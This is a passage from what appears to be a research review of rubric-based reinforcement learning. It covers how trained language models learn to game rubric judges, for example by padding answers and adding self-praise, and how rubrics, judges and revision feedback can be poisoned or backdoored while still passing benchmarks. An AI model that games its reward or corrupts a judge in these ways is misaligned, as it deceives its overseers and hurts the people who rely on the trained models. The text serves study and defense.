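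Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score 77.09% of the time on average, up from 70.11% before repair. The strongest competing method reached 73.97%. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew only slightly, from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. Accuracy reached only 71.69% when the attacker described possible defects without writing out bad answers. The repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons of trained policies.

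Repair improved the rubrics from all five writers that Yang and colleagues tried, but the choice of writer could matter more. On JudgeBench, repair raised the score of GPT-4.1's rubrics from 61.5% to 64.8%, while DeepSeek V4-Flash's rubrics scored 83.5% before repair and 87.5% after. JudgeBench rewards correct answers, so some of DeepSeek's lead may come from solving the problems and writing the solutions into the criteria.

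In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite filled every role except the verifier, which was GPT-4.1-mini. Yang and colleagues warn that the quality judge's errors can enter the revised rubric. The judge can also miss a defect. In the ivermectin case, the rubric writer had described 0.0% as "the only defensible packet-faithful answer", so an attacker could submit that answer and get full marks. If the same model acted as quality judge and reasoned the same way, it would find no defect and leave the rubric unchanged. A quality judge from another company might catch the mistake, but DeepSeek failed every hard task that Opus 5 failed, which suggests that this isn't guaranteed.

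## Training runs that show what models learn from faulty grading

During training, a policy gets far more chances than a single attacker to discover what a judge will accept. In May 2026 Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect by training copies of one model against a weak judge and a strong one. The policy trained against the weak judge increasingly gained credit for criteria it hadn't met. The strong judge made far fewer mistakes, but the policy trained against it still learned to write long answers. Frontier models that didn't see the rubric usually preferred the answers the model gave before this training.

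### One policy, two judges

The four main runs, two in medicine and two in science, all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used RubricHub's rubrics. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and gpt-oss-120B judged the other, with the same training settings. Mahmoud and colleagues chose these judges after comparing candidates' verdicts with the majority vote of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

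| Judge | Agreement with panel, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement with panel, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

"Wrongly credited" is the share of all verdicts that accept a criterion the panel rejects. The stronger judge has open weights, so a developer could have improved these verdicts without a closed model, though at a higher running cost. Wang and colleagues trained their best medical policy with the weakest candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as the judge. Their rubrics were different, but some of that policy's training reward may have come from criteria it did not meet.

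### The exploitation rate

A rising training reward can come from better answers, from more judging mistakes or from both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues saved the policy every 25 steps and had the training judge and the panel grade its answers to 300 test prompts. Their **exploitation rate** covers only the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint. It is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

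exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the judge newly credits it, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2 and the panel unanimously rejects only the first, the rate is 5/10, or 50%. If even one panel member accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero, so the measure is conservative.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better under the weak judge, as their rates also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 percentage points.

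The rate can also rise because real improvements run out, so mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. The panel's scores suggest that this happened and that the answers then got slightly worse. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising.

The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as grader. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Training with the weak judge therefore still improved the score, but the steps after 200, more than half of the run, brought no further gain.

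The panel is also an imperfect standard. On about 3,200 medical verdicts by human experts, its members had macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over met and unmet criteria) between 79.7 and 80.9. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120B, scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The panel was thus no closer to the experts than the strong judge was, and some of the credits it rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

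### Three types of judging mistake

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case and a smaller model sort the descriptions into three types. One criterion in their data can illustrate all three. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood).

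| Mistake | Share | An answer that could wrongly get credit |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Compares plasma with red cells but never mentions hemodilution |
| The judge treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | Says that mild anemia is normal in pregnancy, leaving the cause unstated |
| The judge matches too loosely | 29.4% | Says only that blood volume increases |

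GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of general limits in rubric judging rather than one model's weaknesses. But OpenAI made both judges and the model that described their mistakes, so the pattern could still be specific to OpenAI's models.

The first type is partly the rubric writer's fault. Qi and colleagues often found that generated rubrics bundled several requirements into one criterion. Splitting these criteria would give the judge fewer chances to give full credit for half an answer.

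### A stopping signal that needs no panel

Few developers can afford a panel of frontier models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a measure that uses only the policy, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each test prompt, and then calculate how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

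gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write if shown it. Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier.

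This would let a developer without access to frontier judges decide when to end a run. But the gap measures how closely the policy's answers resemble answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric's criteria are wrong.

### Why a better judge can't repair an incomplete rubric

In the medical run with the strong judge, the three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

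| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for these ratings biased the result somewhat, because they told the models to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar comparison with different instructions and policies. In medicine, its two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of decided pairs, respectively. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%. The reversal in medicine therefore looks real, though its size is uncertain. In science, the result depends on which model is the judge.

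Mahmoud and colleagues trace the reversal to what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on whether the answer was correct or avoided a fault. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every falsehood or digression that might appear in a bad one.

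Suppose a rubric has nine one-point criteria for facts and a tenth for not inventing eligibility rules. A short, accurate answer that includes five of the facts scores 6 out of 10. A long answer that includes all nine, along with two false claims about side effects, scores 10. Even a perfect judge would give these scores, and GRPO would teach the policy to write more like the long answer.

The policy did change in this direction. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. By weight, it met 42.5% of the criteria that reward content, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria that guard against faults, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

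As a policy met more of the content criteria, its answers made more claims, but the proportion that were false stayed about the same. The answers became less accurate mainly in that each one contained more errors. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the policy on a more balanced rubric to test the cause.

Better judging still reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The imbalance also appears in rubrics that frontier models didn't write. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, 76.1% of the weight goes to criteria that reward content.

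### Planting a known bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to trace a policy's bad habit to one of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training environment in which researchers add one known bias to an otherwise ordinary judge. Qwen3.5-27B grades each answer by the rubric and separately checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The reward is:

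reward = ordinary score + α·b

Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer with an ordinary score of 0.50 would therefore score 1.00 if it had the feature, beating an answer with an ordinary score of 0.70 that lacked it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and on HealthBench. They defined the start of exploitation as the step by which the biased reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also tested how often Qwen3-4B could produce each feature on request.

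| Feature the judge favors | Exploitation starts, VerInstruct | Exploitation starts, HealthBench | Success on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 | 100% |
| Blessing phrases | Not during the run | Step 68 | 98.7% |
| A particular format | Step 301 | Not during the run | 66% |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 | 95% |

The policy found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. The researchers measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds of the feature among successful answers divided by its odds among the rest. Blessing phrases on HealthBench had a ratio of 1.02, so ordinary training did not discourage them. Self-praise had ratios of 0.57 and 0.53, meaning it was more common in poor answers, so rewarding good work initially discouraged it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern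 held when the researchers changed α.

Once the policy had found a bias, how quickly it exploited it depended on how easily it could produce the feature. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, where the feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. In the two runs where the policy didn't exploit the bias, the feature was probably too rare at the start, since GRPO can't reinforce a feature that never appears in any answer.

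Self-praise was the most harmful bias and the last one the policy exploited in both datasets, so a short trial run would have missed it. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and the policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1.

These results suggest that two developers could use the same biased judge and see different effects. One developer's medical model would fill its answers with blessing phrases, while the other's instruction-following model would show no sign of them. A clean result from one developer would therefore be weak evidence that the judge was safe for another.

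The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the point where exploitation starts, without seeing the planted bias. Running on Qwen3.5-397B, the agent gave estimates that were off by a total of 167 steps across six runs, compared with 274 for the coding agent Claude Code running on Claude Opus. Developers may therefore not need a closed frontier model to monitor their runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

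### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* addresses shortcuts that are rewarded at every step. For example, a policy might learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because many rubrics reward good organization. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4o-mini scored Qwen3 policies during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored them every 20 steps. Without a remedy, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%.

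The remedy leaves a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every step. It omits the same criteria for all answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. The judge already grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

With half the criteria dropped, the same policy averaged 30.1% instead of 28.2% on HealthBench-Hard over steps 400 to 600. On ResearchQA, the science benchmark, it averaged 57.4% instead of 50.4%. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, Sonnet's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it.

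Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time, and the shortcut is still rewarded the other 75%. Dropping similar criteria together raises the chance of losing both to 50%, and this version did better at every model size.

Dropout can't add a missing criterion. It would probably also do little about a judge that gives self-praising responses higher scores on every criterion, because any random subset of the criteria would have the same bias.

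### Making criteria count together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes faulty grading to the weighted sum of rubric scores, which lets a model make up for one serious omission with several easy points. In a first test, which edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the ordinary rubric reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

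They then trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics with several ways of combining the verdicts. "Coverage" is the trained model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, and "appropriateness" is its score on separate physician-written criteria about whether the answer makes the right decision for the user.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
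| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Appropriateness fell by more than half under the weighted sum. The policy trained on it answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. ProRubric's policy wrote about 5,300 characters and met both. ProRubric's groups follow the stages of a medical protocol, such as ruling out an emergency, and each has a clause stating what would make an answer fail it.

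Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so summing the criteria is part of the problem. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing. In medicine, a developer could get ProRubric's benefit by asking the judge for one overall rating, but in science the overall rating recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

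No version came close to the untrained model's score of 54.1. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to ProRubric still adding up the scores of its groups. But the version with a single group has nothing to add up, and it scored only 36.9, so the sum can't be the only cause. The missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues describe are a plausible second cause.

In three projects, medical policies trained on RubricHub scored higher but got worse by another measure. Together, the projects used three different training judges, including ByteDance's Doubao-mini, so the judge alone is unlikely to be the cause. The rubrics are a more likely cause, although the policies also shared a model family, Qwen.

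### Revising rubrics while the policy learns

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a Qwen3-8B policy to write research reports and revised its rubrics at every step.

1. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria for each prompt from the results of a web search. These stay in use throughout.
2. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's new answers and the existing criteria. It adds positive criteria for strengths that the rubric misses and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look precise.
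3. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers.
4. The system deletes added criteria on which all answers score the same and keeps a limited number of those that separate the answers most.

Revision improved average results by up to 2 points over the initial criteria, and the advantage grew as training continued. However, the last step selects criteria for their influence rather than their correctness, so it would keep a mistaken criterion that half the answers meet and drop a sound one that they all meet.

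*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* starts from human-written rubrics and adds criteria that o3-mini draws from comparing eight pairs of answers per prompt. Each pair has one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. The added criteria improved results by up to 8% over the human rubrics alone. The paper also proves an upper bound on the error in the training update, proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a correct criterion therefore tightens the bound, but the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric is sound.

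Shan and Shao warn that when rubrics change along with the policy, feedback loops can form and the criteria can gradually drift. If the rubric writer comes to treat a common fault as a strength, the next policy update will reinforce that fault, and the writer will see it more often.

### How many extra calls each remedy needs

The remedies differ greatly in how much they depend on a strong model. The estimates below are for applying each one to Mahmoud and colleagues' medical data, with 12,519 prompts and five passes. The table also includes RubricArmor, by Yang and colleagues.

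| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Wrong verdicts | None, but each judge call costs more |
| Rubric Dropout | Shortcuts that pay at every step | None |
| ProRubric | Easy points that offset a serious omission | About 12,500, before training |
| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | Several per round for up to seven rounds per prompt, before training |
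| DR Tulu's revision | Faults that emerge during training | About 63,000, during training |
| Online elicitation | Faults that emerge during training | About 560,000, during training |

The last two methods carry the greatest access risk, but the rubric writer need not be a frontier model. Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, as both rubric writer and judge. The policy's average score rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 58.3 after 1,000 steps, while the version with OpenAI's models reached 59.6. Both versions still depended on a frontier model, because they had first been trained on about 16,000 examples from GPT-5.

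## Experiments with deliberately altered rubrics and judges

In 2026, the main experiment on deliberate tampering found that someone who can edit only the text of a rubric can make a judge far less accurate in one area while its benchmark results stay about the same. Policies trained on the judge's choices got worse. The experiment used general rubrics, and no published experiment appears to have traced the effects of a poisoned collection of per-prompt rubrics, or of a compromised frontier model that writes rubrics, through training to a finished policy.

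### Four places to tamper

| Place | Access an attacker needs | Policies at risk | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric writer | Control of the model, its training data or the material it reads | Any policy trained on its later rubrics, across many developers | No compromised frontier writer |
| Stored rubric or public dataset | Permission to edit a file | One developer's policies if the file is private, or those of everyone who downloads it if it is public | Edits to a general rubric, followed through to trained policies |
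| Judge | Its training data, its parameters or the service that hosts it | Any policy it grades during training | Backdoored judges without policy training, and openly biased judges with it |
| Feedback for revising rubrics | The labels or scores that guide the revision | Any policy trained with the revised rubric | Falsified feedback for general rubrics and for chatbot instructions |

Compromising a frontier model that writes rubrics would give an attacker the widest reach, but it would probably require a position inside the provider or influence over the model's training data. Models that search the web when writing rubrics are easier to influence. DR Tulu bases its initial criteria on search results, so a planted web page could affect the rubrics for any prompt whose search returns it.

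Altering a public dataset takes much less access, perhaps one stolen account, but a reused dataset such as RubricHub can reach several research groups.

### Changing a judge's preferences without failing the benchmark

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, studied a common routine in which a developer revises a rubric, confirms on a benchmark that a judge using it still picks the right answers, and then applies it to prompts in a target area without a similar check. The attacker in their experiment can rewrite the rubric but can't change the judge, the prompts or the answers. The attacker also has small labeled samples from both the benchmark and the target area.

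They call the resulting failure rubric-induced preference drift. Let A(R, D) be the share of answer pairs in dataset D on which a judge with rubric R agrees with the reference labels. An altered rubric R′ causes drift if two conditions hold:

A(R′, benchmark) ≥ A(R, benchmark) − ε

A(R′, target) < A(R, target) − τ

Here ε is a small tolerance and τ is the smallest loss that counts as drift.

The experiment used two preference datasets for helpfulness (UltraFeedback and ChatbotArena) and three for harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB and Anthropic's hh-rlhf). Ding and colleagues combined them into four pairings of a benchmark with a target, and tested each rubric on 1,000 new answer pairs from the benchmark and 1,000 from the target. The open-weight Qwen3-14B was the judge.

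| Benchmark | Target | Benchmark accuracy, original → altered | Target accuracy, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | ChatbotArena, real-world questions | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
| UltraFeedback | ChatbotArena, creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

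Target accuracy fell by up to 9.5 points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness. Random guessing would score 50%, so on RMB the judge went from fairly reliable to little better than chance. Three of the four benchmark scores rose, so a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have considered the edit an improvement.

Target accuracy also fell with judges that had played no part in tuning the rubrics. It fell by 2.1 to 21.7 points with Gemma-3-27B and by 3.9 to 18.8 with DeepSeek-V3, though DeepSeek-V3 isn't fully independent because it had rewritten the rubrics. The smallest falls could be chance, but the largest, both on RMB, could not. A developer who switched to another judge but kept the altered rubric would therefore still have much of the loss in accuracy.

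Reading the rubrics didn't expose the problem either. In blind comparisons, two language models and human reviewers preferred the altered rubrics to the originals. Ding and colleagues conclude that the alterations changed how much weight the judge gave to different qualities, and that the rubrics weren't badly written. This weakens one argument for rubrics over scalar reward models, that people can read and correct the criteria. A reviewer can find a rubric clear and sensible without seeing which answers it will favor. Someone who compared the two versions for signs of tampering might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

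Some drift can occur without an attacker. Rubrics revised only to improve benchmark accuracy lost 0.9 to 4.7 points on three of the targets and gained 2.4 on RMB. These figures probably overstate the accidental harm, because Ding and colleagues chose the most damaging candidate that passed the benchmark.

### From altered rubrics to worse policies

To see whether the damage reached trained policies, Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 answer pairs from each dataset, once with the original rubric and once with the altered one. They then trained policies on the labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimizes:

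loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability under a fixed reference model, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. A wrong label swaps y⁺ and y⁻, so training pushes the policy towards the worse answer.

A modest fall in accuracy can remove most of the useful signal. If the judge labels 61.9% of 20,000 pairs correctly, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 4,760. At 52.4% accuracy, the margin falls to 960.

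DeepSeek-V3 then compared answers from policies trained on the two sets of labels. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy trained with the altered rubric, where 50% would mean no difference. The helpfulness runs used the pairing with real-world questions, and the harmlessness runs used hh-rlhf with PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Training data | Test prompts | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
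| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

Two scalar reward models, one for each task, also put the win rate on target prompts at around 40%. Their agreement with the earlier result matters because DeepSeek-V3 had also edited the rubrics. The policies trained with altered rubrics were often no better than before training. In one example, a policy gave a one-token answer where a short explanation would have helped, and in another it refused harmless requests.

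The policies also got worse on benchmark prompts, even though the altered rubrics had passed the benchmark. Accuracy measures only how many labels are right, so two rubrics with accuracies of 67.4% and 69.1% could disagree on as few as 1.7% of pairs or as many as 63.5%, depending on how far their mistakes overlap. If the altered rubric's mistakes mostly favor one kind of answer, such as refusals, the policy can learn that preference while the rubric's accuracy stays the same.

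Ding and colleagues didn't train policies on the RMB pairing, so the effect of the 27.9-point fall on a policy is unknown. In their survey of rubric research, Chen and colleagues call the damage irreversible because replacing the rubric doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Replacing the rubric alone wouldn't repair the policy, but the experiment didn't test whether retraining on clean labels would.

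### Three defenses

Ding and colleagues tried three standard precautions: giving the judge two or four correctly labeled examples, taking a majority vote of three judges, and requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark. The table shows how many points lower target accuracy still was than with Qwen3-14B and the original rubric.

| Target | No defense | Labeled examples | Majority vote | Second benchmark |
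|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Majority voting among the three judges recovered only 0.1 to 3.7 points. All three used the same altered rubric, which pushed their verdicts in the same direction. Voting might help more if each judge had a separately written rubric, but the experiment didn't test this.

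The second benchmark helped most on three targets and not at all on RMB. On RMB, the altered rubric scored higher than the original on the additional safety benchmark (89.2% versus 86.9%) and still caused the full 27.9-point fall. The results may also overstate how well this defense works, because the researchers applied the stricter requirement to rubrics they already had. An attacker who knew about both benchmarks could have prepared rubrics with both in mind.

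The most direct remedy is to collect labels in the area where the rubric will be used. With 200 labeled pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to reveal the drop on RMB, but a sample of this size could miss the drop on creative writing. A checksum on the rubric file would catch a secret change, but not a harmful edit that the developer had approved.

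*PReMISE* (2026) treats each combination of judge and rubric as a separate evaluator. It checks whether each evaluator predicts human preferences and resists answers that exploit the rubric's wording, then edits the rubric where the evaluator fails.

### Whether the result applies to per-prompt rubrics

Ding and colleagues used one general rubric for each type of task, pairwise labels and offline training. The recipes compared earlier mostly use a different weighted rubric for each prompt and score new answers while the policy learns. An attacker would have to alter thousands of these rubrics to affect as many prompts, and each altered criterion would determine only its share of the score. But a policy whose new answers are scored during training can adapt to an altered criterion and produce more of whatever that criterion rewards, which a fixed set of answer pairs doesn't allow.

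The effect also depends on how closely the judge follows the criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a model reverse the meaning of HealthBench criteria, leaving the conversation and answer unchanged. The judge, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty despite a manual check. A judge that ignores most changes to a criterion would weaken an attack, but it would also be a poor judge for ordinary training.

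More capable judges follow the rubric much more closely. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models grade reports on computer security, passing a report only if it met every criterion. Between 2% and 100% of the correct reports passed, depending on the rubric, while changing the judge usually moved the result by only a few points. A better judge may therefore give a developer more accurate verdicts when the rubric is sound, but it may also apply a corrupted rubric more faithfully.

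### Backdoored judges

An attacker can also corrupt the judge instead of the rubric. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behavior when its input contains a particular signal. They trained judges to give high scores to answers containing the signal, and trained the attacker's own model to include it in every answer.

The experiments compared three levels of attacker access, with 10% of the judge's training examples poisoned. An attacker who could only add text to the training data raised the average score from 1.3 to 2.3 out of 5 with the most obvious kind of signal, and gained nothing with two subtler kinds. An attacker who also controlled the labels raised the score from 1.4 to 3.0 with the obvious signal. Full control over the data raised it from 1.5 to 4.9, although GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers at about 1.6.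 With full control, poisoning just 1% of the data still produced the top score 81% of the time.

Placing the signal in the rubric instead of the answer also worked, and the corrupted judge gave top scores in 67.5% of cases. A rubric with sound criteria could therefore still activate a corrupted judge.

Ordinary testing could miss the backdoor because poisoning changed the judge's behavior on clean answers very little. In the main full-control case, its agreement with GPT-4o-mini on those answers was 42.5% before poisoning and 45.0% after. Tong and colleagues removed the effect by averaging the judge's parameters with those of a second judge, which cut the share of top scores from 93.8% to zero. Averaging requires access to the parameters, so a customer of a hosted judge would have to rely on the provider to do it.

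Tong and colleagues didn't train any policy on the corrupted scores. Their attacker's model already produced the signal, whereas a policy in GRPO training would first have to produce it by chance. A backdoor with a rare signal might therefore never affect the policy, but a preference for something common could affect it quickly.

The nearest evidence from live rubric training is the CHERRL experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which planted known biases in the judge. In the instruction-following runs, the policies that learned to exploit a bias scored 23.7 to 27.3 on a related benchmark, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without a planted bias. But on the general benchmark Arena-Hard, four of the six affected policies scored about the same as or better than the corresponding clean policy, so a developer who relied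 on Arena-Hard would probably have missed the problem.

These experiments all reward a feature that someone could find in the text. They do not test whether a judge's scores can pass on a trait without any visible sign of it.

### Falsified feedback during revision

Developers often have a model revise a rubric after showing it cases that the judge got wrong. An attacker who controls those cases can influence the rubric without editing it directly. Ding and colleagues' experiment partly tests this route, because the model that rewrote their rubrics received some falsified feedback with no indication that it was false. Its revisions were meant to improve the rubric but made it worse on the target.

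Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, studied the same weakness in system prompts, the standing instructions given to a chatbot. GPT-4.1 repeatedly revised a prompt using numerical scores for the chatbot's answers. The chatbot initially complied with about 7% of harmful requests. Revising the prompt using harmful requests didn't raise this rate when the scores honestly measured helpfulness. With two other honest measures, one of them for correctness, the rate rose by 16 and 18 percentage points, so the choice of measure matters even without tampering. When the scores secretly rewarded harm, the rate peaked at 54%, although the instructions still told GPT-4.1 to improve helpfulness.

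An attacker without access to the real scores could raise compliance by 23 percentage points by inserting fake scores into users' requests. Clearly marking which text came from users reduced the increase to 7 points. The same precaution could protect rubric revision when the policy's answers appear alongside the feedback, but it wouldn't help if the scores themselves were false.

Revising a rubric can also make it worse without an attacker or false labels. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models review rubrics for gaps and ambiguity. When the models reviewed a good handwritten rubric, they added requirements that were never part of the task, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another rubric, a review deleted a broad criterion learned from people's labels, and the share of unexpected omissions that the judge caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

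The proposed remedy is to approve each change only after measuring how the affected criteria perform. If a report fails n criteria, each receives 1/n of the credit for a correct rejection or 1/n of the blame for a wrong one. A criterion gets full credit when it is the only one that a flawed report fails, which means that deleting it would let the report pass. Of 186 criteria deleted in the reviews, 78 had caught a flaw that no other criterion caught, and only two had contributed to a wrong rejection.

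The best version combined this accounting with protection for criteria learned from human labels. It kept nine of ten drifting rubrics within 5 points of their starting quality. Asgari and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker. It also depends on labeled examples, which can miss harm on other prompts, as happened with Ding and colleagues' rubrics after they passed a labeled test. False labels would also corrupt the accounting.

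### The missing end-to-end test

The lack of a full test of a poisoned rubric dataset or frontier writer doesn't prove that such an attack would fail. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works and reviewed 45, but they accepted preprints only if an author had more than 5,000 citations, which could have excluded new work. Chen and colleagues' survey has a section on security threats to rubrics, based mainly on Ding and colleagues' experiment, CHERRL, and a study of how rubric wording affects safety judges.

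*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that GRPO with rule-based rewards is essentially robust to poisoned preference labels because it doesn't use preference labels. That protection doesn't extend to rubrics, which bring outside judgments back into the reward. Training with mechanical checks is also still open to other attacks. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) implanted a backdoor by poisoning less than 2% of the training data, without changing the reward check.

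Researchers could run a safe version of the missing test with a private copy of RubricHub. They could add a criterion for a harmless feature to a known share of its rubrics, train policies on the original and altered copies, and count how often the feature appears in each policy's responses. Training a new rubric writer on the altered copy would show whether the feature also spreads to prompts outside the collection.

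## Experiments on hidden preferences carried by a judge's scores

In subliminal learning, a model passes on a preference through training data that show no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues first showed this in 2025 by training student models on a teacher model's text. Two studies from 2026 found that a judge's choices or scores alone can also pass on a preference. In both, the judge was a version of the student, and the effects were mostly small. One also tested judges built on other models and detected no transfer.

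### Learning a trait from a teacher's text

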